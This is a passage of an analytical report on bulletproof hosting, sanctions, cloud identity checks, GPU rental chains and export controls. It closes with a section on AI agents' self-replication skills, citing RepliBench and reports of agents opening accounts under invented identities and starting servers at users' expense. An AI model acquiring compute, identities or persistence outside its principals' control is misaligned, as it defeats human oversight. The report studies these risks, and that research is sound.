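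### Still scanning after the raid

THE.Hosting's network was still scanning a week after the raid, although the security company ELLIO had expected attacks from it to stop on the day itself. ELLIO's *Sanctioned, seized, still scanning* (2026) reports that the company's sensors recorded about 20 attacking addresses from the network on the day of the raid, 28 the next day and 32 the day after.

The raid may still have had some effect. The investigators searched data centers only in the Netherlands, whereas the address blocks that WorkTitans was announcing in August 2025 were listed under Latvia, Portugal, and Bosnia and Herzegovina. Scanning also needs very few machines. ELLIO's figures would not show a customer who lost a database in the raid or an attacker who had to rebuild a control server.

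It is more surprising that the network was still connected at all, because KrebsOnSecurity had found that WorkTitans reached the internet solely through MIRhosting, which said it had paused its services. Perhaps the pause didn't cover everything, or another carrier connected the network. WorkTitans' registry entry from June 2025 lists ten networks it planned to exchange traffic with.

### Did the sanctions fail?

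The sanctions did not shut Stark down, but the Dutch case depends on them because they created the offense the two men are suspected of committing.

Without the sanctions, prosecutors would probably have had to show what the men knew about their customers' attacks, which is difficult when a company can plausibly say it knew nothing. Nesterenko said in 2024 that Stark was one client among many and that MIRhosting had received no actionable complaints about it. Under sanctions law, investigators can focus on whether the men supplied a listed company or its owners, and check contracts, invoices and bank records for evidence.

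The sanctions were therefore more useful as a first step toward prosecution than as a remedy, though nothing suggests that the EU planned this. The arrests came two days short of a year after the sanctions, and were possible because the suspects and many of the servers were in an EU country. The Neculiti brothers were not among those arrested, and UFO Hosting is in Moscow. If a court acquits the two men, it will be harder to argue that the sanctions achieved anything.

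Authorities can also seize servers before a host has time to react. Dutch police seized 127 servers from Zservers in February 2025, the same week that the United States, Britain and Australia sanctioned the company, according to *FBI seizes ‘bulletproof’ hosting site accused of facilitating child abuse, money laundering* (Martin, 2026). Stark, by contrast, had nearly a year to react between its sanctions and the raid.

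### yalishanda's house arrest

The long-running host yalishanda apparently kept its servers after losing its operator. Intel 471 identifies the operator as Alexander Volosovik, the owner of Media Land in St. Petersburg. The United States, Britain and Australia sanctioned Media Land in November 2025, a few months after the US sanctioned another Russian host, Aeza Group. The EU followed in July 2026.

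The day after the EU acted, American prosecutors unsealed an indictment from December 2024. The US Department of Justice's *Three Russian Nationals and Two Companies Indicted for International Cybercrimes* says that criminal groups used Media Land and a sister company to target 42 victims in 21 states, and that the victims lost more than $62 million. Prosecutors accuse Volosovik and two alleged associates of conspiracy, fraud and other crimes, but the three men live in Russia.

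Yalishanda's hosting service continued for months after the first sanctions. In late April 2026, a customer complained on the criminal forum Exploit that the service had been down for several days, and the forum banned yalishanda. Intel 471 then found a Russian court record about an appeal against Volosovik's house arrest. The case concerns payment instruments and financial fraud, so it may be unrelated to the hosting business or Western pressure.

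Intel 471 took 2,240 customer domains that were active before the outage and checked what had become of them by June.

| Customer domains | Number | Share of the 2,240 |
|---|---|---|
| Active in June | 1,439 | 64% |
| Active, on known yalishanda servers | 1,156 | 52% |
| Active, elsewhere | 283 | 13% |
| No longer active | 801 | 36% |

Intel 471 emphasizes that 1,156 of the 1,439 active domains, about 80%, were still on known yalishanda servers. Those 1,156 domains are only about half of the domains that were active in April.

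Intel 471 gives no figure for normal turnover, so it is hard to say how much of the loss the outage caused. Criminal domains don't last long anyway. If domains disappear at a steady rate, an average remaining life of four and a half months would produce the whole drop in two months without any disruption (e^(−2/4.5) ≈ 0.64). That lifetime is plausible, since the domains that Alrwais and colleagues saw moving between malicious blocks lasted 6.7 months on average, and most others in those blocks were gone much sooner. A similar count from February to April would have shown how many domains yalishanda normally lost.

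The figures could also understate the damage. They track only domains that existed in April, so they don't show whether new customers stopped coming. And a domain can keep pointing to a server that no longer does anything useful.

Much of the service survived yalishanda's house arrest, which isn't surprising because the front-end servers were at 19 hosting companies and could keep running without yalishanda. Intel 471 suggests that someone else may be maintaining the service, or that customers may be using what yalishanda had already set up. The first explanation is more likely if yalishanda rented the servers by the month, because somebody must have kept paying for them.

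### Where the customers went

Customers leaving yalishanda moved 84 domains to Cloudflare, more than to any other provider. They moved others to Great Flower, Reg.ru, Akamai, Amazon, DigitalOcean and Vercel. Intel 471 concludes that some customers would rather risk detection at a well-known company than stay with an underground host. It adds that the moves are not evidence that these companies knowingly help criminals.

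Customers may have left some of the 84 websites on the same machines and only replaced yalishanda's front-end servers with Cloudflare's proxy service. Cloudflare's service hides the machines where customers keep their content, as yalishanda's servers did.

New sellers have also appeared, but not all of them can be replacements for yalishanda. The clearest replacement is reming, a former reseller that seems to have started its own service after the outage, at $80 for one domain. Fluxy launched a similar service in late March, about a month before the outage, and Otus first advertised in December 2023. An established competitor, ccweb, stopped selling openly in mid-2025. Intel 471 thinks ccweb may have feared the authorities, but could not confirm it.

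Intel 471 says that customers move to other hosts and demand survives. That is probably right, and it fits what happened to Stark. But for yalishanda, the direct evidence is only 283 domains that were active elsewhere, and some of those may have moved to yalishanda servers that Intel 471 hadn't identified.

### Virtualine and its protection plan

On October 27, 2026, the FBI seized the domain of the hosting provider Virtualine. Since March, Virtualine had advertised an "additional protection plan" for customers who attracted police attention. When an official request arrived, Virtualine would move the customer to an unaffiliated shell company and switch the server back on. The advertisement appears in the US Department of Justice's *“Bulletproof” website domain seized in international law enforcement operation* (2026).

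Virtualine was an important target. It received almost a fifth of the criminal payments that the blockchain analysis company TRM Labs traced to bulletproof hosts in 2026, according to *Officials seize domain of top bulletproof hosting provider Virtualine* (Kapko, 2026). Nearly 44% of the direct payments it received came from one Russian drug marketplace.

The seizure's effect is still uncertain. Losing the domain makes it harder for customers to find the host and log in, but their servers don't depend on it. TRM Labs notes that a domain seizure alone doesn't show that the operator has stopped working or that customers have lost their servers. The Justice Department said in its announcement that Virtualine hosts a new website that sells sexual images of children "to this day".

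The Russian technology news site CNews reports in *Выведен из строя знаменитый «пуленепробиваемый» хостинг. Домен изъят ФБР* (2026) that Virtualine also lost most of its servers. That is hard to reconcile with the department's statement, unless the child abuse site was on one of the few servers left.

At the time of the seizure, the department had not named Virtualine's operators or announced charges. Further action may follow, because police in Germany, the Netherlands and Britain took part in the investigation (Markovic, 2026, *FBI seizes Virtualine, bulletproof hosting provider that promised to shield criminals*).

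Wes (2026), in *[GAME THEORY] The Criminal Host Sold a Recovery Plan*, an article for the security blog AlphaHunt, proposes judging Virtualine by whether it can restore service to a customer it already had. This is a better test than whether the brand reappears, since anyone can register a new domain and use the old name. As of November 3, there was no evidence that Virtualine had restored service to any such customer. But the test only works if some customers lost their servers, and seizing a domain may not have cut off any.

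### Hosts with nothing to transfer

Investigators could follow Stark because each transfer of its AS number and address blocks left a public record. A host that only rents servers from other companies has no such assets to transfer. To change its name, it needs a new website and new accounts with its providers, and no public registry lists those accounts.

Sanctions are harder to enforce against a pure reseller because a cloud company has to recognize a sanctioned customer before it can refuse them, as the law requires. After the US sanctioned Funnull in May 2025, it kept using IP addresses at Amazon and Microsoft through accounts in other names.

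Seizures are also harder because the rented servers belong to ordinary companies in several countries and may hold honest customers' data. Police would do better to seize the reseller's records, as they did with MaxiDed.

But the companies a reseller rents from can cut off its service without a court order. Yalishanda's front-end servers were at 19 companies, few enough for an investigator to contact in one day. If all 19 had closed the accounts at once, the service would have gone down until yalishanda could rent replacements. The length of the outage would have depended largely on whether the companies recognized the same customer signing up again.

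## Would identity checks on cloud customers make such renting harder?

A hosting company can turn away a returning customer only if it recognizes them, and most collect little information that would help them do so. The US Commerce Department asked about current practice in 2021 and learned that cloud companies had no standard questions for new customers, but normally asked for an email address and a means of payment. Customer identification, also called know-your-customer checks, would require them to establish who is renting, as a bank does when someone opens an account.

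### The American proposal

On January 19, 2021, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to propose a rule requiring cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers. According to the order, foreign hackers were renting American servers and moving to new ones before investigators could obtain the records, and foreign resellers made this easier. President Biden's October 2023 order on AI added duties concerning resellers and the training of AI models. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) combined the requirements of both orders in a draft rule, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (BIS, 2024).

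The draft covers American companies that rent out computing, storage or networks on which customers can run their own software. The services covered include virtual private servers, dedicated servers, free trials, content delivery networks and proxy services. The draft excludes domain registration and the foreign subsidiaries of American providers.

A provider would collect each customer's name, address, payment details, email address, phone number and login IP addresses. It would then verify the identities of foreign customers and of any foreign "beneficial owners", people who control a customer company or own at least 25% of it. BIS let providers choose the verification method, as long as it gave them a "reasonable belief" that they knew who the customer was. Providers would keep the records for at least two years after the account closed or the customer last used it.

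| Who is renting | Who checks them |
|---|---|
| American customer with only American owners | The provider confirms that they are American, and no further duty applies |
| Foreign customer, or American company with a foreign owner | The provider, normally before opening the account |
| Foreign customer of an American reseller | The reseller, which counts as a provider |
| Foreign customer of a foreign reseller | The reseller, and the American provider must make sure that it does |

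Suppose Northfield is American and Larkspur is a foreign reseller. Larkspur would have to check the identity of the foreign criminal who rents the VPS at 203.0.113.70. Northfield would keep a copy of Larkspur's written procedures and certify them to the department every year. If Northfield knew that Larkspur was breaking the rules and had not fixed the problem, Northfield would have 30 days to end the relationship. BIS defined "knowledge" to include deliberately avoiding the facts, so a negligent provider could not protect itself by leaving complaints unread.

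These duties depend on Northfield knowing that Larkspur is a reseller. If Larkspur signed up as an ordinary customer, as most of MaxiDed's merchants did, Northfield would verify Larkspur and have no reason to ask about anyone else.

The draft would also let the department bar a particular foreign person, or customers from a whole country, for up to a year at a time. But providers would have at least 180 days to comply, far longer than the minutes a bulletproof host needs to move its customers.

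### Reports on AI training

Under the same draft, an American cloud company would have to tell the department within 15 days of learning that a foreign customer was using its machines to train a large AI model that could assist cyberattacks. BIS planned to set the technical threshold later. The report would identify the customer and give the estimated number of calculations, the expected dates, the type of chip, and the customer's precautions against theft of the model. Foreign resellers would report through their American provider.

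This duty applies to training a model but not to running an existing one. *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that identity checks on training usually involve large, identifiable customers who commit to long jobs. People using a finished model send many small requests, often generated by software, which are harder to tie to a person.

Feldgoise and Dohmen, researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, supported the customer checks despite their limitations. They advised BIS to delay the AI reports until allied countries adopted matching rules, presumably because customers could otherwise train their models elsewhere.

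### Is it law?

The public had until April 29, 2024, to comment on the rule. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, lists it as proposed and not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025. The department does not appear to have finalized or withdrawn it since. Trump revoked Biden's AI order in January 2025. This removed the basis for the AI reports and for much of the section on foreign resellers, but left the 2021 order in place.

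The 2023 order only told the department to propose requiring cloud companies to check their customers' identities, although *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes it as having imposed those checks. BIS (2026) issued a rule in November 2026 on remote access to advanced AI chips, but that rule is an export control aimed at restricted countries.

India has imposed a broader duty since 2022. Its cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, directed data centers and VPS, cloud and VPN companies to record customers' reasons for renting and their validated names and contact details, and to keep these records for five years after the customer leaves. Several large VPN companies removed their servers from India rather than comply. The European Union's NIS2 directive requires verification of people who register domain names, but not of people who rent servers.

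### What a check would cost a bulletproof reseller

Identity checks could stop the crudest sign-ups. In 2016 two hosting companies leased servers to Alrwais and colleagues for a business with an invented owner. Asking for the owner's passport would probably have stopped both applications.

For a more serious reseller, identity checks would mainly raise costs. MaxiDed's margins were thin, and about 20% of its bulletproof servers went offline early because of complaints. In the earlier example, a merchant kept $26.80 a month from a server. If customers rented by the month and the merchant had to pay for a new identity after every early shutdown, the profit would disappear once an identity cost $134 (0.20 × $134 = $26.80). At $50 per identity, the merchant would still keep $16.80.

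The real effect would probably be smaller. Merchants could raise their prices, since customers were already paying about 50% more for a dedicated server that allowed abuse. A merchant banned by one provider could also use the same passport to sign up with another.

Customer records might be more useful than identity checks. Recorded Future connected Stark's successor companies through a reused Gmail address and phone number. A provider that kept every customer's payment details and login addresses could find similar links among its own accounts, even if every name was false.

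### Who would get through anyway

Some commenters told BIS in 2021 that the rule would be ineffective because malicious customers are savvy enough to avoid identity checks. The checks would still stop some careless criminals, but the objection is serious for account mules, whose documents are genuine.

The exemption for Americans is another weakness. Someone using a stolen American identity only has to persuade the provider that the identity is theirs. A foreign host can also rent through an American shell company, as one of the hosts in Arnold's analysis did. The draft would require the provider to verify the company's foreign owner, but the provider would first have to discover that the company had one.

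Many criminals could avoid a rule for American providers by renting elsewhere. Four American companies, DigitalOcean, ColoCrossing, Amazon and Microsoft, hosted 14% of the new botnet control servers that Spamhaus counted in the first half of 2026. Other American hosts would add to that share, but the rule would not cover any server rented from a foreign company outside the United States.

In December 2009, China's registry began requiring identity documents from people registering .cn domain names. Spammers largely abandoned .cn, but many moved to Russia's .ru, so the checks helped the Chinese registry much more than they helped people receiving spam. Servers are at least as easy to replace with foreign ones as domain names are, so identity checks on cloud customers in one country would probably have a similar result.

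### What honest customers and small hosts would pay

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, warned in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) that law-abiding foreigners might also choose non-American clouds to avoid the risk. ITIF wanted the government to publish more evidence of the abuse, which was reasonable because BIS admitted it lacked the data to put a precise value on the rule's benefits.

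BIS's cost estimate is hardly more precise, at between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year. The range is wide partly because nobody knew how many resellers the rule would affect. BIS counted 25 companies at the low end and 1,837 at the high end. The high figure works out at about $93,000 per company, which an honest reseller the size of MaxiDed could not afford. MaxiDed had less than $40,000 left in an average year before paying for staff, offices or equipment.

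BIS refused to exempt small firms because attackers could then use them to reach everyone else, but it offered to let American resellers adopt their provider's identification program instead of designing their own. Each check would still take an employee about 20 minutes. At $100 an hour, that labor costs $33, more than five months' revenue from a $6-a-month VPS. A host that sells cheap servers would have to automate the checks or raise its prices.

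The checks would also end lawful anonymity for foreign customers. A dissident who rents an American server to criticize a government would have to trust the host with a real name and address. The draft would limit which employees could see the records and require security measures such as encryption. But it is meant to help investigators obtain those records, and a hostile government might try to get them by other means.

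*Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) notes that critics have said identity checks for cloud customers conflict with privacy rules. BIS considered this objection and believed that the information was either unprotected or covered by exemptions, but European regulators might not have agreed.

### The November 2025 guidance

In voluntary guidance published on November 19, 2025, CISA and its partner agencies advised internet service providers to ask new customers for proof of identity, bank details and company information. A provider can test a bank account with a one-cent payment. It can also ask the applicant to send a code rather than receive one, because bulletproof hosts may use email addresses and phone numbers that only receive messages.

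Most of the guidance is about blocking. The agencies advise providers to compile a list of addresses, ranges and networks that they are highly confident are malicious, and use it to filter traffic. They also want the industry to agree on a code of conduct and write it into the contracts under which networks exchange traffic. For example, providers could block all the malicious ranges in an autonomous system for 90 days, then ask its operator to confirm that the abusive customers had gone. If nothing had changed, they would block the ranges for another 90 days.

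This would put serious pressure on a host like Stark, which had its own network, but much less on a merchant with one server at each of 50 cloud companies. The agencies hope blocking will push criminals toward legitimate providers that respond to complaints, but agile bulletproof hosts already rent from such providers.

To protect innocent customers, the agencies advise providers to consider for each filter whether to block a single address, a range or a whole network. Providers should record when and why they set each filter, and unblock addresses that have passed to honest users. Anyone whose address is blocked should be able to ask why and get a prompt answer. The agencies also suggest exempting known content delivery networks, whose normal behavior can look like fast flux, and letting customers with a different tolerance for risk opt out. These precautions are sensible, but a small provider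 may not have the staff to review its filters regularly.

### Sharing records of banned customers

Identity checks would do far more damage to an agile bulletproof host if providers also shared what they learned. One of MaxiDed's merchants rented from 276 providers. If one provider banned such a merchant and told nobody, the other 275 might still accept the same passport and card. If all 276 shared their bans, the merchant could no longer use that identity at any of them and would have to buy a new one.

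Proposals to regulate AI computing face the same difficulty. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes auditing how much computing cloud companies provide to each customer, which could show whether the companies were obeying any future limits on certain customers. It concludes that the companies would probably need a platform to share information, because a customer could split its work among several of them.

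CISA's guidance encourages providers to share malicious addresses but doesn't propose a common list of banned customers. BIS came closer with a draft rule that would let providers apply for an exemption from the identity checks if they ran a good program for detecting and stopping abuse. BIS would look more favorably on applicants that cooperated with investigators and joined a consortium to analyze shared data without exposing individuals. ITIF, which criticized the rule, also wanted clear legal arrangements for cloud companies to share information with the authorities.

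Companies would find it hard to share records of banned customers without exposing individuals. They could convert each customer's card number into a scrambled code and compare the codes. But in a typical 16-digit card number, at least six digits identify the issuer and one is a check digit, which leaves at most a billion possibilities per issuer. A computer could quickly scramble all of them and match the results against the shared codes to recover the original numbers. To prevent this, the companies would need a secret key or a system that reveals only whether two records match.

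A shared list would also spread mistakes. If a criminal rents servers with a stolen passport, the list will name the victim, who may then be unable to rent from any member. BIS's draft would require each provider to offer some remedy to customers who fail a check or whose details someone has misused. With a shared list, a correction by one company would have to reach all the others.

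## Could AI chips be rented through a chain that hides the user?

The machines that bulletproof hosts are known to resell can handle websites, email and botnets, but a large AI model needs graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once and cost far more to rent. Nobody has published evidence that a bulletproof host resells GPUs. Other intermediaries do resell them, and outsiders have had trouble establishing who was using some of them. The best evidence of this comes from disputes over Chinese AI companies and US export controls.

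### Who sells GPU time

Large clouds such as Amazon and Microsoft rent out GPUs alongside their other services. Neoclouds, which are newer companies such as CoreWeave, mainly rent out GPUs. Marketplaces such as Vast.ai list machines belonging to many separate owners, and aggregators pass on offers from several sellers. The research firm SemiAnalysis collects prices from all of these for its rental indexes, because quotes are "scattered across many venues" (SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*).

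Brokers privately match buyers with sellers. In *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), SemiAnalysis says it spends a good amount of time helping AI labs find GPUs to rent. It compares renting a cluster (a group of linked servers) in early 2026 to buying drugs.

A company that has signed a long contract can also sublease the GPUs it doesn't need. Hardly any public data exist on how often this happens. Tunguz (2026), an investor who follows the market closely, asked in April which AI startup had bought too much capacity and was selling it at a discount, and called the market opaque. The question suggests that subleasing is common enough to affect prices but doesn't confirm it, and Tunguz couldn't name the seller.

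### What one large model needs

Suppose someone wants to run a trillion-parameter open-weight model, which anyone can download. At one byte per parameter, the model takes up 1,000 GB. Nvidia's H200 chip has 141 GB of memory, so the model needs eight of them (1,000 / 141 = 7.1). A standard server holds eight, which leaves 128 GB for the text the model is processing.

The customer therefore has to rent one whole server. Jarvislabs' *NVIDIA H200 GPU Price (October 2026)* (2026) and Hyperbolic's *How Much Does an NVIDIA H200 Cost in 2026?* (2026) give recent prices. Both companies rent out GPUs, and each company's comparison makes its own prices look good.

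| Offer for eight H200s | Per hour | For 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Jarvislabs, October (eight times its price for one) | $36.72 | $26,400 |
| Amazon, reserved in advance, July | $47.76 | $34,400 |
| CoreWeave, July | $50.44 | $36,300 |
| Large clouds without a reservation, October | $80–85 | $57,600–61,100 |

Even the cheapest of these costs about 180 times as much as MaxiDed's median dedicated server for abuse, which was $146 a month.

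But several sellers charge by the hour, so nobody has to rent for a month. Five hours at Jarvislabs' price would cost about $184. Jarvislabs also advertises "spot" capacity at half the normal price, though a seller can usually take this capacity back at short notice.

The user can sometimes rent fewer chips, because the model fits on four H200s if it is compressed to half a byte per parameter. Large clouds rent H200s only in groups of eight, according to Jarvislabs, but some smaller sellers offer single chips. Four chips from four different owners would be a poor substitute for four in the same server, because the chips have to exchange data constantly and the internet is much too slow for that.

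Older chips don't save much either. The H100 has 80 GB of memory, so the uncompressed model would need 13 of them, which means renting two eight-chip servers. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that neoclouds' customers were paying $2.74 an hour per H100 in mid-October, while the median advertised price was $3.53. At the lower price, 16 chips would cost $43.84 an hour, more than Jarvislabs charges for eight H200s.

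Advertised chips may not be available. *ClusterMAX 3.0*, SemiAnalysis's rating of GPU clouds, reported in September that supply had "gone to zero" (Nanos, Harshe and Kruse, 2026), and Jarvislabs warns that "available" often means a waitlist. One server for a few hours is probably still much easier to find than the large clusters that AI labs compete for.

### What each company in a chain can see

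Suppose Northfield, the invented host from earlier examples, owns a server with eight H200s and keeps it in another company's data center. An AI startup has a one-year contract to rent the server but no longer needs it. A broker finds a customer to take over the remaining months, collects the rent and passes on the login details.

| Company | Whose name and payments it sees | Power draw | Network traffic | Contents of memory |
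|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data center | Northfield's | Yes | At most the volume | No |
| Northfield | The startup's | Yes | Volume and destinations | Possibly |
| Startup | The broker's | Only if it kept its monitoring tools | Only if it kept its monitoring tools | Possibly, if it kept administrator access |
| Broker | The customer's | No | No | No |

Only the broker deals with the customer, and it can't see the machine. Northfield can see much of the machine's activity but thinks the startup is using it.

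Power draw doesn't help Northfield much, because a server like this uses about 10 kilowatts at full load, whoever is running it. Network traffic is more useful. Northfield might notice logins from a new country, but the startup could have hired staff there, and the contents of the traffic are normally encrypted.

The owner of a computer can often read its memory and might learn from it which model is running. But an honest cloud company promises customers not to look, and recent Nvidia chips have a mode that encrypts the customer's data so the owner can't read it. Even a complete copy of the memory might not contain the customer's name.

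The chain works just like reseller chains for ordinary servers. Northfield could forbid subleasing or require the startup to name any new user, but it would still depend on the startup to tell the truth.

### Moonshot and the chips in Thailand

The Beijing company Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, and it scored close to the newest American models on benchmarks. A senior White House official then said that Moonshot had acquired Nvidia's best chips illegally and had also used such chips remotely through an unnamed intermediary in Thailand. Stanciuc (2026), in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*, says the official had not coordinated the accusation with the Commerce Department, which enforces the export controls. Stan (2026), in *White House*, says Nvidia's chief executive at the time, Jensen Huang, disagreed with the official.

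The two accusations differ legally. Buying the chips for use in China without a license would have been illegal, but renting them in Thailand generally wasn't. A few days later BIS, the department's export-control bureau, began listing the countries where Chinese companies rented chips, along with those that had black markets for smuggled chips.

In November, Bloomberg reported on documents showing that Moonshot agreed to rent 32 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips inside China, where the US does not allow Nvidia to sell them. Moonshot disputes the documents (Stan (2026), in *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China*). If they are genuine, someone had already brought the chips into the country, but it may not have been Moonshot, because a company can rent chips that another company smuggled.

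Moonshot also reportedly sought Nvidia capacity from European neoclouds (Hess, 2026, *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*). It had a $150 million deal for a data center in Indonesia, but dropped it the week the US announced new restrictions, according to two people cited in The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. At CoreWeave's price, $150 million would rent about 340 H200 servers for a year.

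Nothing reported about the European and Indonesian plans suggests that Moonshot hid its name from the sellers, and it had little reason to while such rentals were legal. The plans show that a company the US wanted to keep away from these chips could find willing sellers, but not that a disguised customer could. The Thai case is closer to a hidden chain, though the official never named the intermediary.

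### Who controlled Megaspeed?

Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that bought Nvidia chips, shows how hard it can be to establish the facts about an intermediary. The Commerce Department began investigating it in 2024 over suspected diversion of chips. The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026) reports that investigators asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, and that Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June. That month, US agents inspected the company with Singaporean officials and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

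Megaspeed says its business is "legitimate and lawful" and that Huang left in August 2025. The two US departments have promised to prosecute "any criminal conduct that may have occurred", without saying that a crime took place (Greenwood and Cameron, 2026, *Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal*).

Singapore's police investigated possible false declarations about server purchases. They did not find enough evidence that Huang had committed an offense, but warned her for knowingly giving inaccurate information that played down her role. They are still investigating Megaspeed and six other people.

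The US case was still open 17 months after the inspection. Inspectors can check whether chips are in the building, but the people using them may be anywhere. The warning to Huang also suggests that a seller checking a corporate customer may be misled about who runs it.

### Which of these rentals were lawful?

Until November 2026, US export law generally let Chinese companies rent advanced chips in other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had concluded in 2009, and repeated in 2014, that providing computing power through a cloud was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

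Unlike renting out these chips, exporting them to a foreign subsidiary of a Chinese company has required a license since November 2023, according to *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements* (2026). A Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia could therefore rent chips from a neighbor even though a seller would need a license to export the same chips to it. In January 2026, BIS agreed to consider exports of H200s to China case by case, with checks on who would use them remotely (BIS, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026).

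The new rule took effect on November 19, 2026. Suppliers now need a license if they know that their chips will go to a data center providing "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent is based in one of those countries. Data centers that already served such customers have 90 days to get a license. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says that the rule makes "contestable" assertions about whether earlier deployments were legal, so some older rentals may be disputed.

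"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's score is roughly its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H200 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so it scores about 15,800. It would take about 760 H200s, or 95 servers, to reach the threshold. The single server in the earlier example is far below it, whoever rents it.

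The threshold applies to one data center or several linked ones, so a customer's rentals at unrelated companies don't count toward a single total. The rule also depends on the supplier knowing who its customers are. It should deter large, open deals like Moonshot's in Indonesia, but will probably do much less to deter a customer hidden behind a broker.

Nvidia reportedly told foreign cloud partners to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China (Udinmwen (2026), in *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*). Since then, sellers of its chips have refused to supply neoclouds that rent any capacity to Chinese companies, according to a CNBC report summarized by Stan (2026), in *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms*. A neocloud can't grow without new chips, so losing its supply may worry it more than a fine. The refusals also give Chinese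 customers a much stronger reason to hide behind an intermediary.

### Stolen access

Some people use AI models through other people's accounts without renting anything. In May 2024 the security company Sysdig described attackers who stole cloud login keys and used them to reach cloud-hosted AI models, including Anthropic's Claude. Sysdig called this "LLMjacking" and estimated that it could cost a victim more than $46,000 a day. It also found signs that the attackers were selling the access to others.

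In a lawsuit made public in January 2025, Microsoft accused a group of using stolen customer keys to generate harmful images with its OpenAI service and of reselling access to the service. Buyers in such a scheme are well hidden from the cloud company because every request seems to come from the customer whose key was stolen.

However, these thieves used models that the cloud company was already running, so the company could see their requests and cancel the key. Someone running their own model would need to rent GPUs, and a hijacked account may not be allowed to rent any, since large clouds commonly limit how many each customer can use. The account's owner would also notice a server costing more than $1,000 a day sooner than a small one.

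Breaking into a neocloud could give a thief access to many more chips. The AI researcher Ilya Sutskever warned in September 2026 that neoclouds "have limited cybersecurity" and that rogue AI agents would try to take one over. He was responding to anecdotes from SemiAnalysis's security tests of neoclouds. Weak security makes such a theft plausible, but the tests don't show that anyone has broken into a neocloud to use its chips.

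### Would a bulletproof host want to resell GPUs?

A bulletproof host would have fewer suppliers to choose from for AI chips than for ordinary servers. EconoTimes took its advertised H100 prices from 34 providers, while MaxiDed alone had used 394 hosting companies, though the 34 aren't a full count of the market. When GPUs are scarce, sellers can also choose their customers. A buyer who spends $26,000 a month is more likely to deal with a salesperson than one who spends $90, but in a sublease the salesperson may talk only to the broker.

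Some of the tricks that work with ordinary servers would also be harder. By Amazon's account, Funnull never paid for the servers it used. Amazon's reserved GPU servers are prepaid, according to IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025), so a customer can't run up a bill and disappear. If a host followed MaxiDed's policy of no refunds, a customer who paid Jarvislabs' price for 30 days and lost the server after ten would lose $17,600, compared with about $97 in the MaxiDed example, so customers would probably insist on paying by the hour.

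But many neoclouds are young companies that have grown quickly and may not have much experience with fraudulent customers. They have also had spare capacity at times. In November 2025 so many of Nvidia's newer B200 chips reached the market that they cost only $0.28 an hour more than H200s, according to Tunguz. By the spring, the gap had widened to $1.80 as demand recovered. If another glut comes, neoclouds and tenants with idle chips will have more reason to accept customers without asking many questions.

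The lack of evidence for bulletproof GPU hosting is only weak evidence that it doesn't exist. MaxiDed's records end in 2018, before most criminals had a use for large AI models, and later studies have mostly looked at websites, email and botnets. Still, there may be little demand for it, because bulletproof hosts charge extra mainly for tolerating abuse that leads to complaints. A model running on a rented server doesn't cause complaints unless it attacks someone from that server's address, so a criminal may be able to rent the GPUs from an ordinary company for less.

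## How close are AI agents to renting and keeping servers on their own?

The known customers of bulletproof hosts are people. An AI agent that kept itself running on rented machines without a person's help would need money, an account under some name, a server, a working copy of its model, and a way to replace whatever it lost. Nobody has publicly shown an agent doing all of this in sequence, even in a test. The evidence for the separate steps is better, and some of it comes from agents acting on the live internet.

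| What the agent needs | On the live internet | In tests |
|---|---|---|
| Money | One agent tried to get some and failed | The best agent matches a professional on about 41% of freelance projects |
| An account | Agents opened free accounts, some under invented identities | Agents could not reliably pass identity checks as of early 2026 |
| A server | Agents started servers or signed up for cloud services at their users' expense | Agents did fairly well at simplified versions of buying computing |
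| A copy of the model | No confirmed case | Agents were weaker at this than at getting money or computing |
| Replacements | Agents reused accounts that an earlier agent had left behind | Agents were also weak at keeping access to a machine |

### What RepliBench measured

In April 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, published RepliBench, a set of 20 evaluations of the skills an AI system would need to copy itself across the internet. In one task the agent has to buy computing from a cloud provider, and in another it has to pass a financial service's identity checks. AISI tests each skill separately so that it can see where agents fail without releasing one onto the internet.

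UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* follows 11 of the 20 evaluations over time. The best model from early 2023 had a success rate below 5%, and by summer 2025 two models had passed 60%. The leading models did best at getting money and computing power, but struggled to copy themselves onto a machine and keep their access to it. Much stronger models have come out since, so these scores now mainly show how fast the skills improved.

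An agent with a 60% average would probably succeed in replicating itself less often than that, because it would have to complete every step. If it had a 60% chance at each of four independent steps, it would get through all four about 13% of the time (0.6^4). With a second attempt at each step, its chance would rise to 84% per step and about 50% for all four. But a cloud company that has just rejected a false identity may look harder at the next application.

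AISI warns that its tasks are simplified and that success on them doesn't guarantee success in a real setting. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review published in February, concluded that models could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to get cloud computing. AISI found that getting computing resources was one of the models' better skills, but both findings can be true because a good average over several tasks can hide one that the models usually fail.

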